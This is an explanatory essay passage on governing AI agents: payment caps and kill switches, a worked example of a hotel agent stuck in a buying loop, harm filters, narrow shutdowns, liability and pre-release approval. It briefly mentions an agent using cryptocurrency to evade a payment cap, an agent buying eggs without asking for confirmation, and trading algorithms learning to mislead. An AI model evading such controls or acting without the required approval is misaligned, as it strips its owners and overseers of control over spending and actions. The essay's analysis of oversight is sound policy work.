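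Agents are easier to limit than chatbots because software can count their purchases, messages and tool calls. The brokerage Robinhood lets customers' AI agents trade only from a separate account that the customer funds, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026).

Payment companies could apply such limits from outside. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton (2025) suggests registering the accounts that agents control, capping the value or number of their payments, restricting what they may buy and flagging unusual activity. In a high-risk situation, a card network or bank could refuse all of an agent's payments, which Denton calls a de facto kill switch. The agent would keep running without access to money, which the network could restore later. Denton leaves open who would give the order, which could be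 a central bank if financial stability were at risk, or a new authority.

An agent might use cryptocurrency to avoid a payment cap, but Denton notes that most of the economy still uses ordinary money, so authorities could watch the points where the two are exchanged. A larger problem is that agents can do harm without buying anything, so a cap would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

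### A worked example: a hotel's purchasing agent

Suppose a hotel uses an agent to buy supplies. On a normal day the agent makes 40 purchases averaging $50, or $2,000 in total. The hotel sets three hard limits that the agent cannot change: $200 per purchase, $3,000 per day and five purchases per minute.

One morning, before it has bought anything else, the agent gets stuck in a loop and orders the same $50 box of towels every second. Without limits it would spend:

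3,600 × $50 = $180,000 an hour

The daily cap would stop the agent after 60 purchases, so the hotel could lose at most $3,000. Without the throttle, the agent would reach the cap in one minute, probably before anyone noticed the problem. With the throttle of five purchases per minute, it would take 12 minutes. If a manager saw an alert and stopped the agent after four minutes, the hotel would have spent $1,000.

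If the cap resets at midnight and nobody has repaired the agent, it spends another $3,000 the next day. Over a three-day weekend, the loop costs $9,000. The hotel can avoid this by keeping the agent off until a named employee restarts it, which is how a trading firm's repeated-execution throttle works.

Other faults show where the limits stop working.

| Fault | Amount spent | Effect of the limits |
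|---|---|---|
| Orders 500 boxes at $20 each instead of 5 | $10,000 | Purchase limit blocks the order |
| Splits that order into 50 purchases of $200 | $10,000 if completed | Daily cap stops it after 15 purchases |
| Pays a fraudulent seller once | $150 | None |
| Pays 4% too much for everything | $80 extra a day | None |
| Buys a cleaning fluid that ruins a $20,000 floor | $45 | None |

The 4% overpayment costs about $29,000 a year, nearly ten times the daily cap, without ever triggering a limit. The hotel could detect the overpayment by comparing a sample of purchases with other sellers' prices each month, and a list of approved sellers would stop the fraud. Neither measure would prevent the damage to the floor. The limits cap only what the agent spends, and damage from bad advice can cost far more than following the advice.

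Denton describes how an OpenAI agent bought a Washington Post journalist a dozen eggs for $31, including a tip and a priority fee, without first asking for confirmation. Any spending cap high enough to be useful would have allowed the purchase, so the agent needed a rule that made it ask before paying.

### What a limit can measure in text

Unlike a trading order, a chatbot's answer has no price or size to check against a limit. Its length is a poor guide to harm, since even a one-word "yes" could persuade someone to stop taking essential medicine.

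A developer can use a second model to estimate how harmful each answer is and block those above a set score. But when harmful answers are rare, even a fairly accurate filter blocks more harmless answers than harmful ones. If 1,000 of a million answers are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block 900 harmful answers and 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers |
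|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the filter | 900 | 9,990 |
| Also flagged by a second, independent filter | 810 | 100 |

With one filter, 92% of the blocked answers are harmless. Blocking only the answers that a second, equally accurate filter also flags removes nearly all of these false alarms, but lets through 190 harmful answers instead of 100. In practice, two filters tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the second would help less than this. A developer can still use such a score as a soft block, for example by holding an answer back for a slower check, but cannot set a cutoff that separates harmful answers from harmless ones as cleanly as a price or size limit separates orders.

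Trading has a similar problem. An algorithm could learn to mislead other traders by placing and cancelling small orders in a certain pattern, even if every order stays within the limits on price and size. In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, Azzutti calls one category of such conduct "AI-dependent" market manipulation, where it may be unclear whether any person intended to manipulate the market.

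Partly for this reason, Azzutti (2024), in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, wants to apply lessons from AI law to trading law, rather than the other way round. Azzutti, a law lecturer at the University of Glasgow, compared the EU's AI Act with MiFID II and found the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems more detailed on risk management, data, documentation, transparency and human oversight. RTS 6 supplies some of the detail that MiFID II lacks, but it has no rules on training data.

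Azzutti would rank trading systems by their AI methods, their capability and how much depends on them, and regulate the riskier ones more strictly. If these systems had to meet the AI Act's standard for human oversight, a person at the firm would have to be able to interrupt them. That person would also have to judge when to do so, because the standard has no numerical trigger. Azzutti's proposal depends on regulators being able to rank systems without legal ambiguity. That may be hard, since ESMA has not managed to distinguish clearly between material and minor changes.

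### Stopping one customer instead of all of them

Many businesses may rely on the same model, so shutting it down can harm customers who have nothing to do with the fault. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the AI Kill Switch Act raises concerns about business continuity. The bill partly addresses this by letting DHS choose a narrower order and requiring DHS to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing its rules.

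Suppose 50,000 businesses use a model, and a fault appears only when it browses the web, a feature that 2,000 of them use.

| What the developer stops | Businesses affected |
|---|---|
| One customer's account | 1 |
| Web browsing | 2,000 |
| The whole model | 50,000 |

If only one customer's agent is causing the problem, the developer can suspend that account without affecting the other 49,999 businesses. But suspending one account would leave 1,999 other businesses exposed if the browsing feature is the cause.

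A narrow stop depends on a correct diagnosis, which may take too long to prevent the harm. The developer could set a time limit for each step, for example by suspending the account first, disabling browsing if the problem continued for five minutes, and stopping the model if it continued for another ten. Moving customers to an earlier version would let them keep working, but only if the developer has enough spare hardware and has recently tested that version with current prompts and tools.

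The developer also has to know which agent did what, just as a trading firm must be able to trace each order. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill Giella describes, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, and revoking their access. These standards would make it easier to find the responsible agent when several companies' agents use the same website or payment system.

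### Who pays for a mistake

Knight and Citigroup lost their own money, so they had a strong reason to improve their controls, though other investors lost money too. Financial regulators also hold firms responsible for changes their staff make to live systems. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, cites the example of Two Sigma, an investment firm that settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025 after one of its researchers altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight.

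An AI developer may lose very little when its product goes wrong. According to LexBlog, Robinhood's disclosures make the user ultimately responsible for an agent's trades. In the hotel example, the hotel pays for the towels, and the agent's developer may earn more because the loop increases use of the model.

The AI Kill Switch Act would add fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its rules and $20 million a day for breaching an emergency order. For a company that earns $500 million a year, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue. For one that earns $50 billion, it is about 15% of one day's revenue, so continuing to operate despite an order could be profitable unless a court stepped in. The fines would go to the government, not to the people harmed.

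An April 2026 proposal would compensate users directly. According to AllMind AI's *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, researchers from Microsoft, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller organisations designed an Agentic Risk Standard that would keep money for low-risk tasks in escrow. Agents with access to a user's funds, for example to trade currencies, could require collateral or an underwriter who shares the risk.

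Collateral of $5,000 from the hotel's supplier of agents would have covered the $3,000 loss from the towel loop, and the purchase records would have proved the fault. But it would have covered only a quarter of the damage to the floor, and the two companies might have argued for months about whether the agent's choice of fluid or the cleaner's use of it had caused that damage.

For losses like these, liability law could give a developer more reason to be careful than collateral does. Denton lists three possible defendants: the agent's developer, the company that deploys the agent and the platform that hosts it. Audits could help settle disputes over who is liable if the auditor could see what the agent did and which version was running.

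### Why approval before release is a poor fit

An exchange is between a broker and the market, and a card network can refuse an AI agent's payment, but there is usually no outside body between a chatbot and its user. Some people have therefore proposed a regulator whose approval developers would need before releasing advanced models, as drug makers need the FDA's approval for new drugs.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Because the regulator can refuse, firms test more than they otherwise would, and a drug company with many future products has good reason to keep the regulator's trust.

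Carpenter and Ezell explain that several conditions make this possible in medicine. The regulator can identify the product, usually a molecule, and the company behind it. It can see that trials are taking place, and researchers have established ways to measure common harms such as liver damage. Companies also can't easily sell a new drug widely in secret.

Carpenter and Ezell see four reasons why advanced AI is a poor fit: the product is hard to define, nobody can confidently list the possible harms or assign them probabilities, the risks may spread from one place to another, and several organisations share the work of building and running a system.

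The first difficulty is especially serious for updates. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, whereas an AI developer may change a product's settings or prompt several times in a few weeks. If each change counted as a new product, the regulator would have to approve prompt edits, but if none did, the service in use would soon differ from the one it had approved. It is also unclear who should apply for approval when several companies share the work. For the hotel's agent, one company may have trained the model, another may have built the purchasing software, and the hotel may have written the instructions.

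Carpenter and Ezell object to copying the approach simplistically, but they think better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of the difficulties. One of the conditions present in medicine may already hold for AI, since few companies can spend $100 million on computing for a single system and a regulator could easily find them. The FDA's change control plans for AI medical devices offer a way to handle updates, but they depend on pass marks for a narrow task. Before a regulator could approve future changes to a general chatbot, it would have to decide which of the chatbot's thousands of uses to test and how much worse the chatbot could get at each.
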